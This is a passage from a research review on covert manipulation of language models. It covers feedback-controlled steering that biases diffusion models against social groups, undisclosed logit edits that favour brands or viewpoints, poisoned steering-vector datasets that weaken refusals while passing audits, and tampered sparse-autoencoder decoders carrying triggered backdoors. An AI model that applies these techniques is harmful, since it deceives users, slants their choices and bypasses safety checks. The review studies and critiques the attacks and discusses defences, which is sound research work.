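Someone who has the letter and can interfere with the serving stack may not need steering, because a logit edit could promote that letter directly without disturbing the rest of the model's calculations. Hashmi and colleagues exclude direct logit edits from their threat model, so their study doesn't show whether steering would be the attacker's best choice. They also exclude prompt attacks, although they cite earlier work in which crafted prompts pulled left-to-right models toward a chosen group. A hidden instruction to prefer that group when in doubt would have been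 the natural comparison.

### The vector and the controller

Hashmi and colleagues made the vector from questions they didn't use in the tests. They completed each question twice, once with the option naming the target group and once with the option naming the comparator group. The vector is the difference between the mean activations over the answer tokens at layer 14, scaled to unit length. They used the words of each option instead of its letter so that the vector would represent the group and not the option's place in the list. During generation, they added the vector after all 32 layers, at every position.

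Earlier work on steering diffusion models fixed the strength in advance. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) computes a direction from a single pass over the prompt and applies it throughout generation. *ILRR* (2026) recalculates its vector at each step by comparing the draft with a reference text, but multiplies it by a preset scale. Hashmi and colleagues instead set the strength c before each pass t from the probability p that the model gave the target letter on the pass before:

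e(t) = 0.9 − p(t−1)

c(t) = 3·e(t) + 0.1·[e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)], kept between 0 and 6

The error e is the gap between the target letter's probability and the goal of 0.9. The first term grows with the error, and the second keeps growing for as long as the probability stays below the goal. If the probability starts at 0.05, the first strength is about 2.6. If the probability hasn't moved by the tenth pass, the strength has risen to 3.4. If the probability then jumps to 0.6, the next strength falls to 1.8.

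This is a proportional–integral (PI) controller, a standard tool of industrial automation. The second term is there because a push proportional to the current error generally stops short of the goal. Hashmi and colleagues show this with a simplified model of how one question responds:

p(t) = γ·p(t−1) + b·c(t) + d

Here b is the question's sensitivity to steering, γ is how much of the previous probability carries over, and d reflects the model's own leaning. Under a constant strength, p reaches 0.9 only if that strength is at least

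c* = (0.9·(1 − γ) − d) / b

This threshold differs from question to question. For example, suppose γ = 0.5, b = 0.1 and d = 0.05. The unsteered probability settles at 0.1, and reaching 0.9 takes a strength of 4. With the first term alone, the probability would settle at 0.4, where the error of 0.5 produces a strength of 1.5, just enough to maintain that probability. The second term keeps increasing the strength until the error is zero.

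Hashmi and colleagues prove that, within this model and for a suitable range of settings, the controller eventually finds the threshold for each question. But the sampler commits all the tokens within 32 passes, and in the illustration the probability would have reached only about 0.57 by then. At the published settings, the controller can't reach its maximum strength of 6 before pass 37, so sampling ends before it can apply full strength to resistant questions. Hashmi and colleagues also didn't record when the sampler committed the answer letter, so the number of useful readings per question is unknown.

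### Results on ambiguous questions

The main test used 400 ambiguous questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in question answering, with Black people as the target group. One question, for example, asks which of two people to hire without giving either person's qualifications, so the right answer is to abstain. Each question appeared with its options in three orders, which made 1,200 prompts. The gap in the table is the percentage of replies that named the target group minus the percentage that named the comparator. A reply that didn't begin with an answer letter counted as invalid.

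| Method | Target | Comparator | Abstained | Invalid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.8 | 11.0 | 76.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Activation Addition | 14.1 | 10.0 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Constant strength of 4 | 34.8 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Constant strength of 3.28 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 3.5 |
| Constant for each prompt, set with hindsight | 35.2 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
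| Feedback | 30.4 | 13.8 | 48.1 | 7.8 | 16.7 |

Feedback raised the gap between how often the model named the target group and how often it named the comparator from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points. Among the earlier steering methods, Activation Addition produced the largest gap, at 4.1 points, and a tuned constant strength reached 4.6. The tuned constant made the model name the target group more often than feedback did, but it also made the model name the comparator nearly as often. It mainly stopped the model from abstaining, rather than making it favor the target group as feedback did.

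The two other constants test why feedback works. The first, 3.28, is the controller's average strength over the 32 passes that mattered, and applying it to every prompt had very little effect. For the second, Hashmi and colleagues gave each prompt the average strength the controller had used on it, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. The gap rose only to 8.4 points, so about half of the effect depended on changing the strength while the model was running.

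The result is similar on other questions from the benchmark. Hashmi and colleagues used 100 of the 400 questions to choose the controller's settings, but the gap was still 16.2 points on the other 300. In three further samples, it ranged from 15.0 to 17.7 points.

The effect depended heavily on the order of the options. The gap was 39.5 points when the target group was option A, but averaged 5.3 when it was B or C. A bias toward answering A can't explain the whole result, because the groups rotate through that position and a model that always answered A would have a gap of zero. But most of the effect came from the third of prompts where the target group was option A, and an attacker wouldn't normally control the order.

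The invalid replies are also hard to interpret. Hashmi and colleagues stress that the matched constant produced nearly three times as many of them as feedback did. But the stronger constant of 4 made only 2.3 percent of replies invalid, fewer than feedback, which is odd if damage grows with strength. The scoring may partly explain this, since it counts a garbled reply as valid if it begins with an answer letter.

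The attack takes little compute. Hashmi and colleagues report about 40 minutes on one GPU, but nearly all of that is spent running the 1,200 test prompts. Computing the vector takes less than a minute.

### Other groups, stigmatising answers and other models

Hashmi and colleagues tried five more target groups on LLaDA, and feedback worked for two of them. With Arab people as the target, feedback raised the gap from −0.2 to 22.3 points, while a constant strength of 4 raised it to 12.8. With old people as the target, feedback raised the gap from −5.5 to 31.8 points, while the constant raised it to 25.8. In both cases, 9 to 10 percent of the replies under feedback were invalid. A more lenient scoring rule, which also accepts replies such as "The correct answer is B", puts the constant at 30.8 points for old people and almost eliminates feedback's advantage.

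The other three attempts failed. Feedback made 59.6 percent of replies invalid when the target was Latino people, 93.8 percent for Asian people and 96.1 percent for White people. With White people as the target, the model mostly repeated answer letters. Weaker constant steering kept the replies valid but widened the gap for these groups by only 1.0 to 2.5 points.

As an unexpected side effect, the Arab vector made the model write many of its answers as lowercase letters, while the controller was measuring the probability of the uppercase ones. Of 580 replies that chose the target group, 480 were in lowercase. Because the controller depends on its measurements, it kept steering on these replies after it had already succeeded. When Hashmi and colleagues included the lowercase letters in the measurement, the average steering strength fell from 4.56 to 3.60. The gap also fell, by 3.8 points,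 but that change was within the margin of error.

The shift was larger on a second benchmark, SocialStigmaQA, with questions about people with stigmatised characteristics. Hashmi and colleagues offered "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as answers. In 1,554 prompts about race, feedback raised the share of stigmatising answers from 17.6 to 58.1 percent, while 17.4 percent of replies were invalid. Most of the invalid replies gave the answer in words instead of a letter, and a rule that accepted such replies left only 1.4 percent invalid. A constant strength of 4 produced 52.4 percent stigmatising answers, but 34.1 percent of its replies gave the opposite answer, against 18.6 percent with feedback. The gap between stigmatising and opposite answers was about 21 points larger with feedback than with the constant strength, compared with 12 points larger in the main BBQ test.

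The vectors represented a biased "yes" or a biased "no", not racial stigma. They came from questions about characteristics other than race, and they shifted answers by a similar amount when the prompt mentioned no stigmatised characteristic. The experiment shows that an attacker can control the answer to a yes-or-no question, which can do harm if the question is whether to trust or hire someone.

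Feedback had little or no advantage in two other diffusion models. In Dream-7B, it raised the gap from 3.3 to 7.5 points, but Activation Addition reached 6.7, and the difference was too small to be conclusive. Hashmi and colleagues had capped the strength at 1 to keep the replies valid, and the controller stayed at the cap throughout, so it acted as a constant. In LLaDA-MoE, which uses only part of its network for each token, the gap rose from 3.0 to 23.3 points with feedback and to 25.6 with a constant. Neither method produced any invalid replies. The controller again had little room to adjust, with an average strength of 1.81 out of a permitted 2. An attacker on LLaDA-MoE would do better with the simpler constant method, which also produced a wider gap than feedback did in the main test on LLaDA.

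All these tests were multiple choice, so the probability of one letter indicated the likely answer. A longer reply has no such letter, but a diffusion model can produce a complete draft at every step. Aigueperse and colleagues provisionally fill in all the masked positions and use a separate program to score the whole draft, for example for negative sentiment. They use the score to decide which tokens to commit, not to set a steering strength. Giving the score more weight moved the text further toward the target but made it less fluent. Their aim was benign control, but an attack could in principle use a similar score in place of the letter's probability. Because their method doesn't change the activations, the choice of which tokens to commit is another point where someone could interfere with a diffusion model.

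### Why one strength rarely suits every question

In the main test, the average strength the controller applied ranged from 2.2 to 4.1 across the middle 80 percent of prompts. The controller applied more strength when the target answer was less likely at the start (a correlation of −0.92), partly because its formula pushes harder when the probability is low.

Experiments on left-to-right models help to explain the pattern. *LSMAS (LLM Security Modeling via Activation Steering)*, by Kuang, Ismail and colleagues, raises the steering strength in small steps to find tipping points, where a slight increase makes a model bypass its guardrails or reverse another security-relevant behaviour. The same team's *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to GPT-2 Small, which had to choose between a reassuring reply, labelled A, and an unsupportive one, labelled B.

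Increasing the strength of a "reassurance" vector steadily raised the difference between the two answers' logits, while random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect. The preferred answer flipped near a strength of zero, which suggests that the two logits were nearly equal without steering. The logits shift gradually and the preferred answer changes when one overtakes the other, so a tipping point of this kind doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The strength needed depends on how far apart the logits are at the start, which varies with the question. The experiment covered only the next token in a small model, so it doesn't show whether longer replies flip in the same way.

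Longer replies can also become incoherent. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small left-to-right models, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. As the steering strength increased, fewer replies lacked the concept but more became incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. The success rate averaged between 11 and 23 percent across all the strengths tried, depending on the model and on how they made the vector. These averages include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength.

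The range of steering strengths that worked varied more by concept than by prompt, and was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. An attacker promoting one idea may therefore find a single strength that works tolerably well on most questions, as happened with LLaDA-MoE.

### The controller in reverse

A provider could use the same controller to reduce bias. Hashmi and colleagues changed the goal from 0.9 to zero and allowed only negative strengths, so that the vector pushed the model away from the target group. On the main BBQ questions, the gap fell from 1.8 to 0.2 points, with 1.8 percent of replies invalid. A constant strength equal to the controller's average gave a gap of 2.2 points. None of these gaps differs reliably from zero, and the model had almost no gap to remove. The test shows that the reversed controller didn't create a large bias in the opposite direction, but it doesn't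 show that the controller can correct a serious bias.

The questions also suited this defence unusually well, because naming the target group was always wrong. In ordinary use, the evidence sometimes points to a member of that group, and a controller that drives the probability of that answer toward zero would then cause errors. Before switching the controller on, a provider would need a reliable way to distinguish questions where that answer is right from those where it is wrong.

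### What carries over to left-to-right models

The steering vector can also be used in left-to-right models, where the method for making it originated. Choosing a strength is difficult there too. The size of the effect may differ, because Hashmi and colleagues tested only diffusion models, and their controller depends on repeated predictions of the same token.

A left-to-right model doesn't make these repeated predictions on its own, but an attacker who controls the generation software could force it to. The software would run the model several times at the same position, with a different strength each time, before sampling a token. This takes extra computation, and a hook that can only alter activations as they pass couldn't do it, so the compromised component would need more control than the one Hashmi and colleagues assume.

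Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations over the first six tokens whether a steered reply would succeed, lack the concept or become incoherent. On concepts absent from its training data, it had a macro-F1 score of around 0.7, where 1 is perfect and the three outcomes count equally. It recognised incoherent replies best and often mistook successes for replies that lacked the concept. By using its predictions to decide which steering strengths to try first, they achieved about 98 percent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. They intended this to reduce the computation needed to tune steering, but an attacker could use it to discard bad openings before the user sees anything. The search still tried up to 20 full replies per prompt and used a second model to judge them, which would be slow and computationally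 demanding on live traffic.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula from layer to layer within a single pass, instead of from pass to pass. The error is the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples, so the corrections can be computed before a user's question arrives. This method improved steering in several left-to-right models, but it doesn't respond to how a particular answer is developing. When Hashmi and colleagues adapted it to LLaDA, the gap on the main BBQ questions reached only 3.1 points.

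## Changing token probabilities to favour a brand or a viewpoint

Hashmi and colleagues excluded logit edits from their attack, but an operator who wants to bias an assistant's answers has no reason to exclude them. Camargo describes a commercial version called Probability Placement, in which the assistant appears neutral while an undisclosed rule in the serving stack raises the probability of a name or description that someone has paid for. The operator runs the rule deliberately, so no one needs to break into the system.

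Camargo's paper is conceptual, with no experiments and no reports of a provider doing this. The numbers in its chart of shifted brand probabilities are illustrative. The evidence on whether the idea would work comes from simple arithmetic and from experiments that other researchers ran for other reasons.

Camargo suggests that a rule of this kind could go beyond inserting a sponsor's name and pair it with words such as "reliable", or mention a rival's drawbacks while omitting the same drawbacks in the sponsor's product. A similar rule could slant political answers. An answer about regulation can focus on consumer protection or on compliance costs, and both accounts can be accurate. An edit that makes one set of facts and examples more likely slants the answer without adding a false statement, so a fact-checker might find nothing to correct. The edit could also be stronger for users whose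 profiles suggest they are receptive. Camargo presents this as technically feasible and does not claim that companies do it.

### What a small push achieves

Suppose someone asks an assistant to recommend a laptop, and it is about to name brand A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The operator adds 1 to C's logit. This multiplies C's probability by e, or about 2.72, which gives 0.54. The three numbers now sum to 1.34, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.37 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.40 for C, so C is now the most likely. If the operator adds only 0.3, C rises to about 0.25 and A stays the most likely at 0.47.

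For a token with probability p and a bonus of λ, the new probability is

p' = p·e^λ / (1 − p + p·e^λ)

The same formula works for a group of tokens that all get the same bonus, with p as their combined probability. The table shows its results for several starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | λ = 0.3 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 13% | 51% |
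| 20% | 25% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 57% | 73% | 95% |

A small bonus raises a brand's probability most when the model is already fairly likely to recommend it. An obscure brand with a 1 percent chance would need a bonus of about 4.6 to reach 50 percent. For brand C, even the bonus of 0.3 could be worth paying for. It changes about one recommendation in twenty, which no individual user would notice, but C would gain about 52,000 recommendations per million such questions.

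An operator could get the same result without editing the logits. A hidden instruction to recommend C, added to about one request in fifteen, would also raise C's share from 20 to 25 percent if the model always obeyed it. The logit edit therefore gives the operator little new power over a simple recommendation, but it allows fine control over the rate and puts no instruction in the prompt that might leak.

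The example also assumes that the model is about to name a brand and that its answer so far doesn't favour one. The probabilities depend on everything the model has already written. If the answer has just praised A's battery life at length, C's probability may be close to zero when the model reaches the name, and a bonus of 1 will do almost nothing. A much larger bonus would force the name in, but the answer would then recommend C after arguing for A. Editing only the probability of the final name works even less well on reasoning models, because they write out long working before they answer.

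### Names of several tokens

Many brand names take more than one token. The probability of the whole name is then a product:

P(name) = P(first token) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

If these probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, the name has a 17 percent chance of appearing. Adding 1 to the logit of the first token raises this to 35 percent. Adding 1 to all three raises it only to 38 percent, because the later tokens were already likely once the name had begun. The first token is usually the best one to change, since the later ones are often ordinary fragments, and biasing them can also make other words that contain them more likely.

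Raising the probability of a brand name's first token can backfire if a competitor's name begins with the same token. For example, two brands, Northgate and Northwind, might have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, with a tokenizer that splits both names after "North". Northwind pays to have 1 added to that token's logit. The probability of "North" rises from 50 to 73 percent, but the split between the two endings doesn't change. Northwind therefore rises from 20 to 29 percent, while Northgate, which paid nothing, rises from 30 to 44 percent.

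Adding the bonus to "wind" works better, raising Northwind to 32 percent and lowering Northgate to 18. But the bonus has to apply only after "North", or the assistant will also mention wind more often in unrelated answers. A fixed list of biases can't do this because it applies the same biases whatever the preceding text.

### Why crude edits damage the text

A fixed list acts at every position in the reply, including many where the favoured word makes no sense. Suppose the token for a brand has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at an ordinary position. With a bonus of 1, a reply of 300 tokens has roughly a one in twelve chance of containing a stray mention. With a bonus of 5, it would contain about four on average. Each stray mention becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one misplaced brand name can lead the following sentences off topic.

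This matters most for API customers, because the commercial setting gives them only a fixed list. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, whose example calls GPT-6.2 Astra, still includes the logit_bias setting, which has no field for conditions such as "only after this word". According to the page, newer reasoning models may not support every setting, and OpenAI recommends a different interface for new projects, so the entry doesn't prove that the latest models accept a bias. Microsoft documents the same setting for its cloud service, except for the reasoning models mentioned earlier.

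A bias set by a customer affects only that customer's own users, so a shop can't use it to change what ChatGPT tells the public or what another customer's chatbot says. On its own site, the shop could just tell its chatbot to recommend the house brand. That instruction would work for names of any length, and the chatbot would fit them into the sentence. An operator can edit every reply on the service and write a rule that depends on the text so far, the user and the topic.

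### How well word scores can steer

The best measurements of a logit edit that adapts to its context come from An and colleagues, whose method the first section introduced. They call it SWAI, for Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference. It turns token counts from texts with and without a given style into scores:

score(w) = [log-odds of w in the target texts − log-odds of w in the other texts] / standard error

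Dividing by the standard error keeps a rare word from getting a high score because of one or two chance appearances. At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. If those 50 tokens start with 50 percent of the probability, they end with 82 percent. Tokens outside the top 100 get no bonus, which avoids most of the stray insertions that a fixed list produces.

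An and colleagues tested three qualities: reading level, politeness and toxicity. GPT-4o judged whether each text had the intended quality, and the table gives the percentage that it judged did. The figures for reading level and politeness are from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Reading level | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GeDi | 39.0 | 22.1 | 52.6 |
| DExperts | 35.1 | 68.8 | 76.9 |
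| SWAI | 84.5 | 77.2 | 78.3 |

SWAI came first each time, by a wide margin on reading level and a narrow one over DExperts on toxicity. The narrow leads mean little because the samples appear to be small. The percentages for GeDi and DExperts are exactly what 77 or 78 replies would give, and at that size a gap of eight points could be chance. The comparison with prompting is weak because, as already mentioned, these Llama models had no instruction training. When asked for toxic text, the prompted model produced it only 0.5 percent of the time, against 38.5 percent with SWAI.

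An and colleagues discuss activation steering but did not test it, so their results don't show which of the two methods works better. To check that the scores caused the effect, they shuffled them among the tokens, and accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary English but used the scores for advanced English, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 9.5 percent. They acknowledge that the method can be used for harmful aims as easily as for helpful ones, since whoever supplies the scores chooses the direction.

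The useful range of strengths was narrow. On reading level, lowering the bonus from 1.5 to 1 cut accuracy to 64.7 percent, and raising it to 2 or 2.5 also made the results worse. The effect on fluency was mixed. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict, was lower with SWAI than with prompting on the reading-level task (8.9 against 12.0) but higher on politeness (25.9 against 18.6). One printed sample, an elementary text about saving the Amazon, wrongly implies that the Amazon is in Africa: "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa." An and colleagues list "other" among the simple words that the bonus promoted in that text. A weak model could have made this mistake without the bonus, but favouring simple words does nothing to keep the content accurate.

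None of the three tasks involved a brand or a political opinion. Politeness may be an unusually easy target because it shows in particular words. The highest-scoring tokens for polite requests include "Thanks", "help" and "please". Supporters and opponents of a regulation mostly use the same vocabulary but differ in which facts they choose and how they connect them. Word counts would probably capture some of this difference ("burden" against "protection") but miss a good deal of it. A brand's name is easy to find, but the words that make a recommendation convincing depend on the product and the question.

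### Watermarks as a precedent

Large services can run a logit edit on ordinary traffic. Camargo's main evidence is watermarking. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a scheme that pseudorandomly marks part of the vocabulary as preferred and biases the sampler toward those tokens. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, moved the approach toward large-scale deployment. Both systems preserve the text's overall quality.

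In the formula for a logit edit, a watermark and a paid placement differ only in how they compute the score s(w), but that difference matters for text quality. A watermark favours tokens according to a pseudorandom rule that depends on the surrounding text, so the choice of tokens is unrelated to meaning and doesn't consistently promote one company. A placement rule favours the same content each time the subject comes up. Watermarking therefore shows that logit edits work at scale, but not that favouring particular content would be equally harmless to the text.

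### Selling influence over tokens

Economists and computer scientists have already worked out how advertisers could pay for such influence openly. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed a token auction for spaces set aside for advertising. Each advertiser provides a language model that writes the advertisement it wants, together with a bid. At each step, the auction blends the models' probabilities for the next token, giving more weight to higher bids. For two advertisers, where μ is the first one's share of the total bids, they considered two ways of blending:

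Linear: q(w) = μ·p₁(w) + (1 − μ)·p₂(w)

Log-linear: log q(w) = μ·log p₁(w) + (1 − μ)·log p₂(w) + constant

The log-linear blend is a logit edit that starts from the second advertiser's logits and adds μ times the difference between the two models' logits, much as DExperts does with its expert and anti-expert. With the linear blend, a higher bid always moves the result toward what the bidder wants, which is not always true of the log-linear blend. This helps the seller because it lets the auction charge as a second-price auction does, with a price that depends on the lowest bid that would have secured the same outcome.

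Dütting and colleagues tested the linear and log-linear blends on a modified version of Google's Bard, using a different prompt to play each advertiser. An invented airline and an invented resort, both selling holidays in Hawaii, shared advertisements when their bids were fairly close. Both names appeared when the airline's share of the bids was between 40 and 75 percent with the linear blend, but only at 45 and 50 percent with the log-linear blend.

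When two hotels competed, they did not share the text. It switched from Gamma Hotel to Beta Resort at roughly equal bids, but near that point the linear blend advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. Names with several parts cause this problem. Once the text contained "Gamma", Beta Resort's model probably still gave a high probability to "Resort". Dütting and colleagues expect further training to fix such errors. At a 40 percent share for Gamma, the linear blend also named Gamma Hotel, although Beta had bid more. They print only one text for each setting, so this could be chance.

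Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, brought the auction into the assistant's answer itself. For each advertiser, their system tilts the model's normal probabilities:

P_i(w) ∝ P(w)·exp(V_i(w)/β)

V_i(w) estimates how valuable the finished answer will be to advertiser i if the next token is w. It serves as the score s(w), and 1/β is the strength. Unlike a fixed word list, this method can give the same word a high score in one sentence and a low one in another. Liu and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers to predict which one an advertiser would value more, and derive the token scores from it.

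Before each token, the system picks an advertiser at random and draws the token from that advertiser's tilted distribution. Each advertiser's initial odds of being picked are based on how valuable the whole answer is predicted to be to that advertiser. After each token, the odds shift toward the advertisers whose distributions made that token more likely. At the end, the system uses the final odds to draw one winner, who pays and gets a link in the answer.

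Liu and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on real search queries about exercise, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each subject. The table compares their method with three others that choose the winning advertiser after the model writes its answer. Revenue and value are predictions on the same scale, and quality is a score for how well the answer serves the user.

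| How the system writes the answer | Revenue | Value to the winner | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any advertiser's influence | 0.288 | 0.356 | 53.9 |
| Adds an advertisement to a finished answer | 0.249 | 0.405 | 66.5 |
| Writes a whole answer for each advertiser | 0.750 | 0.825 | 65.6 |
| Lets advertisers influence each token | 0.831 | 0.857 | 66.5 |

The token-level method earned the most and matched the best quality score. But most of the gain in value came from writing the answer with an advertiser in mind, and mixing advertisers token by token added only about 4 percent to that. The quality score is a poor measure of whether users lose anything. Answers with no advertiser influence score lowest, probably because several of the criteria concern the advertisement, such as how natural and accurate it is. The values are also a model's predictions, not purchases or clicks by real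 customers.

Both auctions leave the advertiser's role visible, either in a space reserved for advertising or through a link. Camargo worries about the same technique used without disclosure. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and said that they would not influence the answers. Users can't confirm such a promise by reading the answers, because output alone can't reveal where in the system a bias was added, as Camargo proves.

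### Whether slanted text changes minds

Bias in an assistant's wording matters most if it affects what people think or buy. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the effect on opinions in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people across two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set up to favour one side. If a participant typed "In my view", for example, the AI might complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

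Afterwards, the participants rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those who had not. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was enough. About three quarters of those who had AI help called it reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that people's attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them, before and after writing, that the AI was biased.

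The result supports Camargo's worry that people may not notice a slant, but the experiment differs from Probability Placement. The suggestions argued openly for one side and appeared as continuations of the participant's own sentence, which may persuade people differently from an assistant's answer. Participants were also giving opinions on public policy, not choosing a product. The experiments measured attitudes rather than votes, although Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election.

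The effect also depends on the strength of the edit. Every biased suggestion in the experiment pushed the same way, whereas a bonus of 0.3 changes only about one answer in twenty. If each changed answer moved its reader by half a point, the average shift across all readers would be about 0.025 points. An operator could get closer to the experimental effect with a much stronger edit, but most answers on the subject would then be slanted, and users and journalists who compared answers would be more likely to notice.

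## Steering vectors and tools supplied by other people

An honest operator can install a harmful component unknowingly, because people share steering vectors much as they share models. In contrast, an operator who uses Probability Placement knows about the edit, and in Wang and Shu's attack the person who alters the model also releases it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this sharing works. The popular program llama.cpp, which runs open models, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models, and the company Goodfire sells steering as a service. Vector sharing is still small compared with model sharing.

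### A dataset with a hidden effect

Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the example texts used to make a vector. The attacker publishes a bundle containing pairs of texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended steering strength, and an equivalence certificate, which lets a user recompute the vector from the texts and confirm that it matches the one supplied. They assume that the user checks the certificate, reads the texts to see whether they look natural, and tries the vector on harmless prompts before installing it at the recommended strength.

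The experiments used two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of vector, which made the model answer in Spanish, in French, in lowercase letters or with bold text. Each dataset had 20 pairs of texts. The attack changed about 120 tokens per dataset, or 4 to 6 percent, but did not change the formatting instructions. Each attack took about ten minutes on one GPU.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues then gave each steered model 100 harmful requests. Three other language models judged the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two judged it so. The judges were told to treat looping, incoherent or off-topic text as safe, so invalid outputs don't inflate the results. With the poisoned vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20 and 55 percent of the requests. With vectors made from the original texts, at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11 percent in seven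 of the eight combinations of model and purpose. The largest increase was for the lowercase vector on Llama, from 4 to 55 percent, although that result varied considerably between the three runs.

The advertised effect remained. In six of the eight combinations, the share of harmless prompts answered in the advertised style stayed within 7 percentage points of the clean vector's share. In the other two, it rose by 8 and 11 points. A user who tested only whether a Spanish vector produced Spanish would find nothing wrong.

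These are small models from 2024, and the attacker in this scenario also picks the recommended strength. For each combination, Aidakhmetov and colleagues used the whole-number strength that produced the most harmful answers without spoiling the advertised effect, so a user who chose a lower strength might see less harm. One of the eight bundles, the lowercase vector for Gemma, would have failed the user's own test, because even the clean version produced lowercase text only 14 percent of the time.

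### Why the certificate didn't help

With the certificate, a user could detect that someone had swapped the vector after computing it from the texts. But here the attacker changes the texts first and then computes the vector from them correctly, so the user's recomputed vector matches exactly and the check misses the tampering.

The user might still notice the changes by reading the texts. Most of the changes replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "poem" with "poetry", though a few were odder, such as "recipe" with "receipt". Aidakhmetov and colleagues didn't test whether human readers would notice, but they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit the texts. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control test and none of the clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. Eleven of those 17 were versions of the same original text. Rejecting a whole dataset after a single flag would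 catch more attacks than these figures suggest, but the auditor flagged nothing for at least one of the eight combinations. An attacker could also run the same audit before publishing and replace any text it flagged.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Inspecting the vector worked much better than inspecting the texts. The inspection needs a reference direction, r, which is the mean activation on harmless requests minus the mean activation on harmful ones. Adding r to a model's activations makes it refuse less. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the clean vectors and r was never more than 0.10 in size, while for the poisoned vectors it averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. An operator can subtract the part of a vector v that lies along r:

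v' = v − (v · r̂)·r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to unit length. On average, this removed 82 percent of the difference in harmful answers between the poisoned and clean vectors. It changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points and made little difference to clean vectors.

An operator can also reject any vector whose cosine with r is too high. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the limit and designed the poisoned texts to stay under it. With a limit of 0.10, the attacker got harmful answers to 5.7 percent of requests, compared with 4.3 percent for the clean vector. They tested only one combination, the lowercase vector on Llama.

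The attack and the defence used the same estimate of r, but a real operator would have to make their own estimate, which might remove less of the harm. The method also works only if the operator knows what kind of harm to look for. A dataset poisoned to favour a brand or disparage a group might not affect refusals, so removing r might leave its effect intact. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test this kind of target.

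The same subtraction works less well on ordinary vectors that happen to weaken refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, it typically reduced the vectors' effect on the success of harmful requests by only 15 to 25 percent. This is surprising because, in five of the six models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction correlated strongly with its effect on the success of one prompt attack (−0.92 to −0.95). The subtraction may fall short because refusal depends on several directions and it removes only one, or because later layers recreate what it removed. The poisoned vectors were probably easier to clean because the attacker had targeted the same direction that the defender subtracted.

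### A tampered sparse autoencoder

Operators may also install a sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers built to make activations easier to understand. Its encoder converts an activation h into a long list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder converts the features back into an approximation of the activation:

h → z = E(h) → ĥ = D(z)

Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as Python programming. An operator can then steer the model by raising or lowering a feature before decoding. During steering, the autoencoder is part of the running model, because the later layers receive ĥ instead of h.

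In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) changed only the autoencoder's decoder. A given activation still produced the same features as in the genuine autoencoder, so looking at the features would not reveal the change. But the altered decoder turned those features into activations that made the model add an unrequested line to the programs it wrote. The line printed "Hello World", a harmless stand-in for malicious code. The researchers trained the decoder on the model's own answers to 25 programming tasks, which it wrote under an instruction to include the line.

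They tested the tampered autoencoders on 139 other tasks, at every layer of three open models. In a second version of the attack, the model was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The table shows the percentage of programs with the added line in the first version, and the percentage of tasks on which the second worked as intended for both years.

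| Model | Line added, median layer | Line added, worst to best layer | Correct for both years, median layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4 | 84.2–98.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8 | 66.9–95.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1 | 50.4–97.8 | 14.0 |

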